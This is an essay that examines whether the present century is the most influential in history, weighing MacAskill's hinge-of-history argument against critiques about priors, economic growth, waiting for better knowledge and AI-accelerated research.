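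He then replaces the uniform prior with a guess about one event, the launch of a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy. He reasons that people alive now are very early. Most technological progress has come in the last 10,000 years, which took humanity from the first civilisations to computers and spacecraft. He thinks it reasonable to expect the launch within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10 percent chance of coming within the next 100 centuries. Either way, an average century in the period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch.

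The second version repeats the worked example's calculation, 10 percent divided by 100, though the 10 percent now concerns the date of an event rather than the growth rate. The agreement between the two results is therefore weak confirmation. Karnofsky acknowledges that 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times lower than his own numbers. The gap is actually 150- to 300-fold, and closing it would take a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430.

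He mentions growth as a further reason to think this century unusual. But growth could continue for almost all of the next 100 centuries he considers. Narrowing them to the 80 or so for which he thinks present growth could last would raise the probability only from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. Growth could raise it further only if it distinguished this century from the others in that era.

The short history of AI research closes most of the gap. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy report that estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially any intellectual work a person can, from little more than how long and how hard people have tried to build it. People have been trying only since about 1956, so the coming decades will add a lot to the effort so far. The report's best guess is 20 percent by 2100, while Karnofsky's is about two in three. If such AI arrives, he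 puts the chances for the two senses of "most important" at at least 50 and 25 percent. Combined with the report's 20 percent, those figures give 10 and 5 percent overall, compared with his 33 and 17. That leaves a gap of only about a factor of three, and growth contributed almost nothing to closing the rest. But this result depends on the 50 and 25 percent figures, which the history of AI research doesn't support.

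### Mogensen on averaging over possible futures

Other critics object to the prior itself. Mogensen first points out that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live in the future. If we knew it was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, a time when survival is in doubt.

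Mogensen suggests that, to fit Parfit's idea, the claim should require only a large expected population, which is compatible with a real chance of early extinction. If N million people are still to live, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/N for being among the million most influential of them. The possibility of early extinction makes N uncertain, so the prior is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average N.

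The average of 1/N can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N, where N is the number of present and future people. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and a 90 percent chance that a trillion trillion will follow. Dividing a million by the average N gives a prior of about 1 in a million trillion for being among the top million people. But if humanity ends now, the chance is 1 in 7,700. Because that outcome has a 10 percent probability, it alone contributes about 1 in 77,000 to the prior, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more.

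MacAskill's 2019 post originally calculated its prior by dividing by an expected number of centuries. He later corrected this, explaining that his prior assumes a given length of civilisation and that he is interested in the claim that we are both at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead. This protects his argument, but only when it is about that combined claim. Mogensen's point still applies to anyone deciding whether to spend resources now, because if humanity ends soon, there will be nobody later to pass them to.

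One in 77,000 is still small because it concerns a million people out of billions. The result is very different for centuries. If there is a 10 percent chance that this century is humanity's last, there is at least a 10 percent chance that it is the most influential of those remaining, since it would then be the only one.

### Ord's higher prior for early people

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, rejects the uniform prior. Some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once, so an early one rules out a later one. He therefore thinks the probability that a given time is pivotal should fall as we look further into the future.

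Ord's model borrows a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening in every period, but we have no idea what that chance is and treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If n periods have passed without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Ord gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1, which changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for the next century is about 1 in 2,000 with Laplace's formula and 1 in 4,000 with Ord's. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the probabilities about 1 in 20 and 1 in 40.

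He notes that the same kind of prior underlies the physicist Richard Gott's doomsday argument. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) explains that, according to the argument, someone who knows how many people have lived so far can be 95 percent confident that the final total will be at most twenty times as large. The argument assumes that the total is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000, and likewise for each further tenfold range. The paper calls this choice fairly standard but contentious. Gott's event is the end of humanity, but Ord's could also be a lock-in with trillions of people still to come, so Ord's prior doesn't require a short future.

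MacAskill replied that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live would give themselves a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The rule's answer also depends heavily on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the Industrial Revolution. The probabilities also needn't add up to 1. If only three people ever live, the rule gives a total of 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4, although one of the three has to be the most influential.

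Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, or for other superlatives when the total population is known. He and MacAskill were addressing different questions, as the missing quarter in MacAskill's example shows. That quarter is the chance that none of the three people sees the event, which makes sense for a lock-in that may never happen, but not for "the most influential person", because there must be one. Another commenter illustrated the distinction with names, saying that the first year in which anyone is called Steve will probably come before the year with the most Steves.

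Ord's 1 in 20 is a prior for living at a pivotal time, not for having influence, and he grants that influence depends on whether people can affect the event. But he has a good objection to the uniform prior. If we applied it without restraint, we would conclude that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the coming century before studying any of the risks, and the number of hypothetical future people seems a poor basis for estimating the risk from, for example, nuclear weapons.

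### Shlegeris on being early

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris disagrees with MacAskill and thinks the surprising thing is mostly how early we live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that we would be among the first hundred billion or so is about 1 in 10 trillion, yet anyone who expects such a future has to accept that we are. Shlegeris estimates that about a tenth of the people who have ever lived are alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being this early. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should therefore demand nearly as much evidence that we are early.

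Someone who took the surprise seriously would conclude that we are probably not early. Perhaps few people will live after us, or we are in a simulation of an early period. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* infers that almost all civilisations are short-lived from the fact that we don't find ourselves late in a long-lived one. None of this counts against the idea that people who really do live early have great influence. Shlegeris finds that idea plausible in its own right, since a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than one spread over many stars.

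MacAskill can resist part of this because he accepts the self-indication assumption, on which our existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. This cancels the inference that the future will be short. As he points out, it still leaves open whether we are among the most influential people in a long future. But once we accept that we are early, the relevant comparison is with other early people, which makes it far less improbable that we are among the most influential.

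Accepting that we are early also weakens the evidence from growth. In the worked example, the growth era made up 1 in every 100,000 centuries, but it makes up 1 in every 100 of the first 10,000 centuries. So for someone who already knows that they live in those first 10,000 centuries, fast growth can have a Bayes factor of at most about 100. MacAskill's remaining consideration, that humanity still lives on a single planet, overlaps with the other two in the same way, so multiplying a full factor for each would count much of the same evidence several times.

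### If most progress comes after growth has slowed

The priors so far are based on counts of centuries or people, but the essayist deBoer uses years in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He argues that one lifetime is a tiny fraction of some 300,000 years of human existence and so is unlikely to contain the most important period. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that the right measure depends on the event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over years and great playwrights over people, but inventions are spread over technological progress. He estimates that about 20 percent of all progress so far, measured by proportional growth in world output, has come in deBoer's lifetime of some forty years.

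That figure depends on where the record starts. Output tripled over those years, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion. A tripling is a fifth of all proportional growth only if output began at about $500 billion, a level the world reached not long before 1820 on Roodman's figures. If we count from his figure of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, the share is about 10 percent, still far more than deBoer's method allows. But Alexander's measure covers only progress up to now, and to compare this century with all others, we also need to know how much progress is still to come.

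One objector on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that faster progress makes a given century more likely to produce a critical technology. But the objector argues that progress comes from thinking and computation, and that a civilisation could go on thinking for millions of years after its economy stopped growing. Most progress, and most critical technologies, might then come after the growth era.

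Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year for four centuries and then drops to 0.001 percent for ten million years. Output doubles about 11 times in the growth era and about 143 times afterwards, and the total stays well within the physical limits. If the decisive technology were equally likely to arrive during any doubling, the chance of it arriving in the growth era would be only about 7 percent. If growth instead ran at 2 percent until it reached the limits, nearly every doubling would fall within the growth era.

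This is a good reason not to assume that the most influential time must be one of fast growth, but it gives little reason to lower a figure as low as 10 percent. It also matters less for any single century than one might expect, because a century of 2 percent growth contains only about three doublings. That is 1.9 percent of the total doublings if growth slows early and 1.2 percent if it runs to the limits. Both figures assume that influence depends only on technological progress. Someone who gave that assumption a one in ten chance, and ignored the other possibilities, would be back at between 1 and 2 in 1,000.

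## Whether the argument picks out the present or the next few thousand years

Even if the most influential century falls in the growth era, that era could last for a hundred centuries. This is MacAskill's first caveat about the argument from growth, and he calls it crucial. Fast growth may show that the era is special, but it gives no reason to think this century is more influential than any other in the next few thousand years. The 1 in 1,000 result came from dividing the era's probability equally among its centuries, so a higher figure for the present would need a separate reason to divide it unequally.

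The comparison with later centuries is also the one that matters for decisions, since nobody can send resources to the past. MacAskill therefore considers a narrower claim, prompted by an objection from Greg Lewis, that we are among the most influential of all the people who will live in the next 1,000 years. This is much easier to believe than the original claim. If we count centuries instead of people, the prior probability that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10. If fast growth lasts for the whole millennium, all ten centuries share it, so the Bayes factor is 1 and growth is no evidence for this century over the others. If fast growth stopped after two centuries, and the most influential century was certain to be a fast one, the probability for this century would rise to 1 in 2. The physical limits don't help much in deciding between these cases, because they show only that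 growth must end within about ten thousand years.

MacAskill also thinks that living on a single planet favours the present, but this feature doesn't separate the present from the next few thousand years either. One disaster could end a civilisation confined to one planet. A given sum of money is also a larger share of a small civilisation's wealth, and people on one planet can communicate almost instantly. But he thinks humanity may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even if people settled the asteroid belt, a message could cross it in about an hour, compared with about four years to reach the nearest star. Someone living in 2500 might have nearly all the same advantages, except that a given sum would be a smaller share of a larger economy. After a century of 2 percent growth, a fixed sum's share of world output falls to about a seventh of what it was.

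### The inductive argument

MacAskill also gives a positive reason to think that later people will have more influence than we do. His argument runs as follows.

1. The influence of comparable people has increased over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have increased.
2. Knowledge and opportunities should continue to increase.
3. So the people to whom we could pass resources should have more influence than we have.

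To support the first premise, MacAskill compares the present with 1600, 1920 and 1970. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. Such a person could not have estimated how long the future might be or known how to improve it. MacAskill puts even more weight on moral mistakes. Europeans in 1600 thought that slavery was natural and women were inferior, and they approved of violence against heretics. A philanthropist of the time could easily have spent a fortune suppressing heresy.

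MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 and 1970 is less clear-cut. By 1970 people knew about nuclear weapons, and computing pioneers such as Alan Turing had identified possible risks from AI. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight, only in the 1980s, and they reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which studies how to value outcomes with different numbers of people in them, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone would reliably have put existential risk ahead of other causes without population ethics. This seems too strong, since Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955, before the field was established, that nuclear war might end the human race.

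As a check, MacAskill also looks at people who wanted only to help their own contemporaries. He thinks their opportunities have improved, even though the world has become richer and solved its easier problems, because nobody in the 1920s could supply the poorest people with cheap lifesaving medicines. Some opportunities in the 1970s were superb, including eradicating smallpox, but he doubts that donors could have identified them in advance, given how often aid had failed.

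For the second premise, he expects people in the future to have better science and tools for thinking, and to have had longer to correct moral errors. We still don't know, for example, how AI and synthetic biology will develop, whether civilisation would recover from a major catastrophe, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. An answer to any of these questions could change what an altruist should fund.

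The comparison with 1600 is convincing, but extending the trend forward is harder. MacAskill expects learning to slow down, and says it may have been slowing for fifty years. But a slowdown would only produce a plateau, and later people would still be at least as well informed as we are. A more serious problem is that influence can rise because an event is getting closer. He counts it in favour of the present that people could do little about misaligned AI decades ago. People can do more now partly because they are nearer to the systems that worry them, and this advantage disappears once the event has happened.

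### Opportunities that close before the knowledge arrives

The value of waiting for better knowledge depends on how quickly opportunities disappear. In MacAskill's example, we have a 60 percent chance of using resources well and a later person has an 80 percent chance, with success worth 1 unit and failure worth nothing. If we add the possibility that the opportunity disappears before she can act, passing the resources on is better only if the opportunity has more than a 75 percent chance of surviving, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If it has a 1 percent chance of disappearing each year, waiting is better only if she can act within about 29 years.

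The answer changes a lot if the wrong choice does as much harm as the right one does good. Our expected value is then 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and hers is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Waiting is therefore better if the opportunity has more than a one in three chance of surviving.

| Chance that the opportunity closes each year | Longest worthwhile wait if mistakes only waste resources | Longest worthwhile wait if mistakes do equal harm |
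|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 29 years | 109 years |
| 5 percent | 6 years | 21 years |

A closed opportunity is not always a loss. Someone in 1970 who saved money for later missed the chance to help eradicate smallpox, but other people funded the work and it succeeded anyway. Missing an opportunity counts against waiting only if the matter gets settled badly or nobody else would have acted.

Extinction is the obvious example, and lock-in may be another. MacAskill depicts the case where advanced AI locks in someone's values as a single spike in influence, which then falls almost to zero. People living after the spike may be far wiser than we are but have very little left to decide.

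MacAskill defines influence using a model from Trammell, in which the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in belongs to a separate discount rate and so doesn't reduce the influence of later times. Even if the inductive argument is right that later people will have more influence if they get the chance to use it, it could still be a poor guide to whether we should wait for them. MacAskill also accepts that each generation that waits leaves less of the future to affect, and that the losses from delay will eventually exceed the gains. The case for preferring the present therefore depends on how fast important matters are being settled, which world output doesn't measure.

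### The growth peak of the 1960s

Perhaps the growth rate could be used to rank the decades within the era by influence. If faster growth means more influence, the present ranks below the mid-1960s. World output was then growing by around 6 percent a year, about twice the 3.1 percent that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026.

Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, argues that growth will probably keep slowing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post on the burden of proof, he added that the slowdown looks more unusual when we count doublings instead of years. World output has doubled about three times since 1965. Earlier in history, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had always brought a higher growth rate, but this time the rate fell by nearly half. He tentatively suggests that the growth rate may already have passed its all-time peak.

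If faster growth meant greater influence, the 1960s would have been more influential than the present. The decade has some claim to being pivotal, since the Cuban Missile Crisis took place in 1962. But the danger came from nuclear weapons and superpower rivalry, and it would hardly have been smaller if the world economy had been growing at 3 percent.

Slower population growth accounts for part of the difference between the two periods, but growth per person also fell, from about 4 percent then to about 2 percent now.

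Absolute change does favour the present. Open Philanthropy puts world output at $74 trillion in 2019, so three doublings earlier it was roughly $9 trillion. Growth of 3 percent on the 2019 figure adds $2.2 trillion in a year, four times the roughly $0.55 trillion that 6 percent growth adds to the earlier figure.

| Measure | Mid-1960s | Recent years | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world output | about 6 percent | about 3 percent | 1960s |
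| Growth in output per person | about 4 percent | about 2 percent | 1960s |
| Output added in a year | $0.55 trillion | $2.2 trillion | Recent years |
| Output added per dollar of existing output | 6 cents | 3 cents | 1960s |

But absolute change doesn't single out the present if growth continues. At a steady 2 percent, the amount added each year will be about seven times larger a century from now, and larger again a century after that, so the measure would be highest in the last years of the growth era. It also fits badly with the definition of influence, which concerns what one unit of resources can do. Dividing the output added by existing output gives the growth rate again, which peaked in the 1960s.

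On a longer view, the 1960s may be only a bump in growth. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes growth as rising over 10,000 years and then staying roughly constant since about 1900. It explains the rise by a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke after about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. If this reading is right, growth rates distinguish the years since 1900 from all earlier history but can't be used to rank the decades since.

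Measuring the pace of a single technology could avoid picking out the 1960s, but different technologies pick out different times. The number of nuclear weapons grew fastest in the years after their invention. According to Vinding, the performance of the fastest supercomputers grew exponentially from the early 1990s until around 2013 and then fell behind the trend. The computing power used to train the largest AI models would pick out recent years. Vinding wrote in 2021 that its rapid growth did not appear to have continued after 2018, but developers have since trained far larger models. AI may well be the right measure, but the reason has to be what it could do to the future, since supercomputers also improved very quickly and nobody thinks that made the 1990s the hinge of history.

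Vinding also questions whether faster growth should raise influence. A lock-in of values could happen in a slow-growing world too, and people there would have more time to gain the understanding and resources they need. If so, a gradual slowdown could mean the best opportunities are still to come. Nobody has shown this either, but it is at least as plausible as the assumption that influence peaked with growth.

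### How much of the remaining change falls in this century

Under the same post by Karnofsky, another commenter objected that he tended to treat two claims as one. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive this century, and the second is that this is the most important century. Several more revolutions of the same size might follow before civilisation reaches a stable state. If nine more were coming, and all ten were equally likely to be the most important, the chance that it was the AI revolution would be 1 in 10. The commenter thought that the number of later revolutions could change this probability by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, with little effect on what people should do now, and that it would be better to argue simply that AI will be "really, really big".

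Karnofsky answered that he had given the two claims separate probabilities. He had also considered a milder phrase, such as "extraordinarily important century", but decided it didn't convey how strong his claim was. The objector remained less convinced than Karnofsky that values will be locked in this century. He could imagine a transition to a post-human world that still left a huge amount of progress for later centuries.

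In a different reply, a commenter argued that this century could be the most important even if the AI revolution is not the most important revolution. The commenter thought later revolutions of equal importance were more likely than not, but that AI might speed up progress so much that a large share of them would also happen before 2100. The commenter saw no real way to argue for a probability as low as 10 percent. In the example with nine later revolutions, even a 10 percent chance that all of them arrive this century raises the century's probability of being the most important from 10 to 19 percent, and a 30 percent chance raises it to 37 percent.

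This reply relies on the general principle that a period is likely to matter if a large share of all remaining growth and technological change falls within it, because growth and new technology drive many important events. For this reason, the commenter thought the thousand years after the Industrial Revolution were probably the most important millennium, whichever revolution turned out to be the biggest.

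This is a better argument than the one from the growth rate, because it compares the present with the future. But at present growth rates, this century's share of the remaining doublings is tiny. Karnofsky's limit of 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's output is about 234 doublings away. The table shows how many of these would occur in the rest of this century and in the next if growth continued to that limit.

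| Growth from now on | Share before 2100 | Share from 2100 to 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year throughout | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 percent, then doubling every year from 2050 | 22 percent | 43 percent |
| 2 percent, then doubling every month from 2050 | 100 percent | 0 |

Even if the economy doubled every year from 2050, more of the change would come in the next century than in this one. For over half of it to come in this century, the economy would have to double about every five months. These results depend on the limit, and the true limit may be much lower, especially for an explosion. Nobody could collect the atoms of a galaxy in twenty years, because light takes far longer to cross it. If output could grow only 10³⁰-fold, or about 100 doublings, yearly doubling from 2050 would put around half of them in this century.

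The principle therefore favours this century only if growth is about to accelerate enormously, and past growth gives limited reason to expect that. In reply to Vinding, Karnofsky wrote that if economic trends were all he had to go on, he might put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5 to 10 percent. He thinks an explosion is more likely than not because of his analysis of AI. So the case for singling out the present rests almost entirely on a forecast about AI, and living in the growth era adds very little to it.

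A large share of the remaining change also doesn't guarantee a large share of the influence. The commenter who had objected to Karnofsky's phrase suggested that earlier periods, such as the rise of the West, the world wars or the Cold War, might have offered better opportunities to affect how transformative AI turns out. Karnofsky replied that the effects of actions in those periods were too chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken closer to the transition. His reply is reasonable and supports MacAskill's first premise, but it also implies that influence will keep rising until the transition happens, so people closer to it than we are will have more influence than we do.

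### From five billion years to a single day

Karnofsky recognises that a century is a somewhat arbitrary unit. In the appendix where he defines his two senses of "most important century", he describes nested periods that get shorter as the world speeds up, from the most important five billion years, for bacteria, to the most important day, for a digital person (a computer simulation of a human mind). A digital person who ran a thousand times faster than a human would live through nearly three years in a day, so a great deal could happen in a day.

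The periods can all be important, because each shorter one lies inside the longer ones. But evidence that a long period is important doesn't show which part of it is. If bacteria had had excellent evidence that they lived in the most important five billion years, they could still have been far off about which century was the most important. Similarly, evidence that the era of anomalous growth is important doesn't show which part of that shorter period is.

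How influential a period in the series looks also depends on whether we measure influence per year or per unit of change. Suppose that each doubling of world output has a 1 percent chance of bringing some decisive event. Faster growth then raises the chance per year, because more doublings happen each year, but leaves the chance per doubling unchanged. The chance per year is about 0.04 percent when output grows by 3 percent a year, 0.08 percent when it grows by 6 percent, and 11 percent if it doubles every month.

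An altruist needs a different measure, the influence of a unit of resources. Suppose that a dollar's effect on a decisive event depends on its share of world output that year. On the assumption above, the event was twice as likely in any given year in the mid-1960s as it is now. A dollar was also about eight times as large a share of output. It would therefore have had about sixteen times as much influence then as it has today, unless people are better at using it now.

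Better judgement may well have offset the fall in a dollar's share of the economy since the 1960s. If a right choice does one unit of good and a wrong choice does one unit of harm, someone who chooses correctly 52 percent of the time achieves 0.04 units of good in expectation, and someone who chooses correctly 82 percent of the time achieves 0.64, sixteen times as much. An improvement of that size since the 1960s would be enough to make a dollar as influential now as it was then. Another sixteenfold improvement is impossible, because even someone who never made a mistake would achieve only 1 unit. On these assumptions, further gains in judgement could raise influence by little more than half, while each further doubling of the economy would halve a dollar's share of it.

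## Why rapid change could raise influence

MacAskill links growth with influence by supposing that the fate of the future may depend on how people manage the invention and use of a few technologies, such as AI or unusually dangerous weapons. When technology advances quickly, people work through possible inventions faster, so they are more likely to reach a critical one in any given period. A simple form of this argument assumes that each doubling of output has some chance of bringing a decisive event.

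Fast change might also loosen institutions and norms, giving people a chance to reshape them before they settle. Civilisation is also still small and confined to one planet, so a given amount of resources is a large share of the total.

### Critical technologies

MacAskill's argument assumes that a few technologies are decisive, that faster growth brings them sooner, and that people alive when one appears can influence its effects. If each doubling of output has a 1 percent chance of bringing a decisive technology, a century of 3 percent growth is about thirty times as likely to produce one as a century of 0.1 percent growth, the rate of the agricultural era.

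| | 3 percent growth | 0.1 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in a century | 4.3 | 0.14 |
| Chance of a decisive technology in a century | about 4 percent | 0.14 percent |
| Length of one doubling | 23 years | about 690 years |

But the chance per doubling is the same in both columns. If output can double about 234 more times before it reaches Karnofsky's limit, the chance of at least one decisive technology by then is about 90 percent at either growth rate. Reaching the limit takes about 5,500 years at 3 percent growth and 160,000 years at 0.1 percent. Faster growth therefore concentrates decisive technologies in fewer lifetimes but doesn't make them more likely to arrive eventually.

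Rapid change also leaves less time to respond. Suppose people have one doubling time after a decisive technology appears to settle how the world will use it. That is about 690 years in the slow world and 23 in the fast one. Such decisions come up thirty times as often in the fast world, but each takes one-thirtieth as long, so the chance that one is under way in any given year is 1 percent in both.

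Whether a year's work then counts for more in the fast world depends on the kind of decision. In a contest, such as a struggle over who will control a weapon, the outcome depends on each side's share of the total effort. If the same number of people take part at any one time, a year of one person's work is thirty times as large a share of a 23-year contest as of a 690-year one. On a technical problem, a year's work contributes the same amount at either speed, but the fast world needs more people working at once. If making the technology safe takes 10,000 person-years of research, the slow world needs about 14 people working throughout and the fast world about 430. An extra researcher adds little in the slow world, where somebody will almost certainly finish in time. In the fast world, the same researcher might determine whether the work is finished in time, or the whole effort might be hopeless.

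A person's influence also depends on how many others are trying to shape the result. MacAskill estimates that the seventeenth century had about a fifth as many people as the twentieth. If the same fraction of people in each century tried to shape the result, the thirtyfold advantage of the fast world would shrink to sixfold. It would disappear if thirty times as many people tried in the fast world.

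Some of MacAskill's remarks also support an objection. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that technological progress depends very little on particular people or events in the long run, because the incentives for it are so strong. Even if only one society among thousands were growing, it would eventually make up the whole economy. He allows that some early inventions could have come centuries or even thousands of years sooner or later than they did, but he finds it much harder to name a technology since the Industrial Revolution that wouldn't have appeared within decades anyway. He thinks the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, who is sometimes credited with saving a billion lives through high-yield crops, perhaps saved tens of millions, because similar crops would have followed shortly afterwards.

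If that is right, hardly anyone can decide whether a critical technology gets invented. Consistent with this, *What We Owe the Future* says that rapid change gives people more opportunity to affect "when and how" the most important changes occur. Control over timing matters more when growth is fast. Twenty years is most of a doubling time at 3 percent annual growth, but about a thirty-fifth of one at 0.1 percent. When growth is fast, a delay of that length therefore leaves time for many other inventions, including defences. If researchers can make a broad-spectrum vaccine before anyone can cheaply engineer a pandemic, the order of the two inventions could matter enormously, even though both were bound to come. This seems the best version of the critical-technology argument, because it works even if inventions themselves have low contingency.

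### Plastic and rigid periods

*What We Owe the Future* compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. MacAskill calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". His main example is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence. By the time of the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the philosophical culture was much harder to change. He thinks people today live in a global equivalent of the Hundred Schools, in which no worldview has yet won. The US Constitution shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The framers wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in the first six years but only once in the last fifty.

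These ideas link growth with influence only if fast change is what keeps society malleable. MacAskill suggests a possible reason in the interview with Patel. People mostly adopt the beliefs of those around them, which works well when little changes from one generation to the next. When the economy doubles every twenty years, inherited advice goes out of date. He says this to encourage people to think for themselves, but it could also explain why fast change would weaken old norms.

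His examples don't fit this explanation well. The Hundred Schools flourished when economic growth was close to zero. Song China, where he thinks ideas had become rigid, was one of the most inventive societies of the premodern world, producing paper money, movable type and new gunpowder weapons. The first eleven amendments to the US Constitution also came before the growth era, when the document was new. Later amendments fit the explanation somewhat better, since Americans passed four between 1961 and 1971, around the peak of world growth. But they had also passed three between 1865 and 1870, after sixty years without any, because of the Civil War.

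The philosopher Eric Schliesser explains the Chinese case differently. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he points out that the age of the Hundred Schools was also the Warring States period, and he sees the same mixture of intellectual fertility and constant war in Machiavelli's Italy. In both places no empire was strong enough to impose one set of ideas. If he is right, plasticity depends on how power is divided, and growth matters only so far as it changes that division. He adds that war isn't the only possible source of plural values. The sociologist Max Weber traced them to an advanced division of labour, which would give growth a larger role, since growing economies tend to become more specialised.

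Schliesser also objects that MacAskill never says how to measure plasticity, and that the same book describes the modern world as homogeneous, with a "single global culture". Without a measure, nobody can say whether values are easier to change now than they were in 1900 or 1600. They might seem easier to change now because people pay more attention to recent arguments than to old ones.

The decline of slavery is probably the best historical evidence in MacAskill's favour. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and almost every country has outlawed it since 1800. He argues that this depended heavily on the early abolitionists and might not have happened without them. If so, a fairly small group of people overturned a very old norm during a time of fast change. But if industrial economies would have abandoned slavery anyway, nobody had much influence over the change.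 *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, cites his account of British abolition as an example of a "strangely naive understanding of history". The dates also fit poorly with the idea that growth weakened the norm, because the organised British campaign began in the 1780s, before growth had sped up much.

There is better support for the narrower claim that new technology creates subjects with no rules yet, and that whoever writes the first rules may have a lasting effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that early decisions about technical protocols, law and open-source software still shape the internet. Governments agreed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, ten years after the first satellite, and have left it essentially unchanged since. Faster growth should create such subjects more often. But these cases are also evidence against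 the idea that change loosens existing institutions. The internet has grown enormously on top of its early protocols, which become harder to replace as people build more on them.

### A small civilisation on one planet

MacAskill thinks the small size of present civilisation should make people substantially more confident in the hinge claim. If humanity settled 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars, and each settlement had as many people and as much wealth as Earth has now, civilisation would be 100 million times larger than it is today. A given sum of money would then be a 100 million times smaller share of total wealth.

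This argument does not depend on the growth rate. In 2019 a billion dollars was about one part in 74,000 of world output, and it would have been the same fraction if output had been growing at 0.1 percent or not growing at all. The share is large because most growth is still to come, if civilisation does spread to other stars, and the growth rate affects only how soon the share shrinks.

The argument therefore favours the past over the present. On Roodman's figures, a given sum was 100 times as large a share of output in 1820 as in 2019, and about 46,000 times as large in 10,000 BCE. MacAskill appeals to the growth of knowledge to avoid concluding that foragers had the most influence. He may well be right, but then the small size of an economy can't by itself explain why the present would be special.

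A larger share also helps more with some aims than with others. Outvoting or outspending opponents requires a large share, but discovering a cure requires enough money for the research, however rich the rest of the world is. A cure also does more good in a larger civilisation because more people can use it. The small-civilisation argument is strongest where people are competing over the direction of a civilisation that will later grow, since everyone who comes afterwards inherits the result.

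Living on one planet might also raise influence by making civilisation fragile, but MacAskill thinks this effect may be small. He cites Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for total existential risk this century, almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence. Reaching a second planet would not be much harder for an AI able to kill everyone on Earth. A second planet would protect against asteroids, but that risk is tiny, and astronomers have found more than 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide.

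People who hold a large share of the world economy now shouldn't necessarily spend it now. MacAskill points out that investments tend to grow faster than the economy. If the return is one percentage point higher than world growth, an investor's share rises about sevenfold in 200 years. This weakens the practical case for acting early, provided that investors can protect their wealth for that long and the opportunities are still there, but it doesn't make the present less influential in his sense.

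### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the first of these arguments to AI. They think that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down. In 2025, they expected AI to match the combined research effort of humans within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

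They begin with an economic model in which returns to research diminish in two ways. Easy discoveries come first, so further progress takes more effort, and people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With the values they use, the model is:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 / (level of technology)^2.4

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, which in this model sustains productivity growth of 1.25 percent. For progress to become ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. To sustain that pace for a decade, effort must also grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, because the difficulty of making discoveries rises ten times as fast. That growth multiplies effort by about 29 over the decade, bringing the total increase to roughly 620-fold.

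AI could greatly increase research effort. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of AI systems doing research could grow 25-fold a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, developers can no longer increase the computing power they use for training, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year after AI matches humans, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. Their model then gives more than 300 years' worth of progress in that decade.

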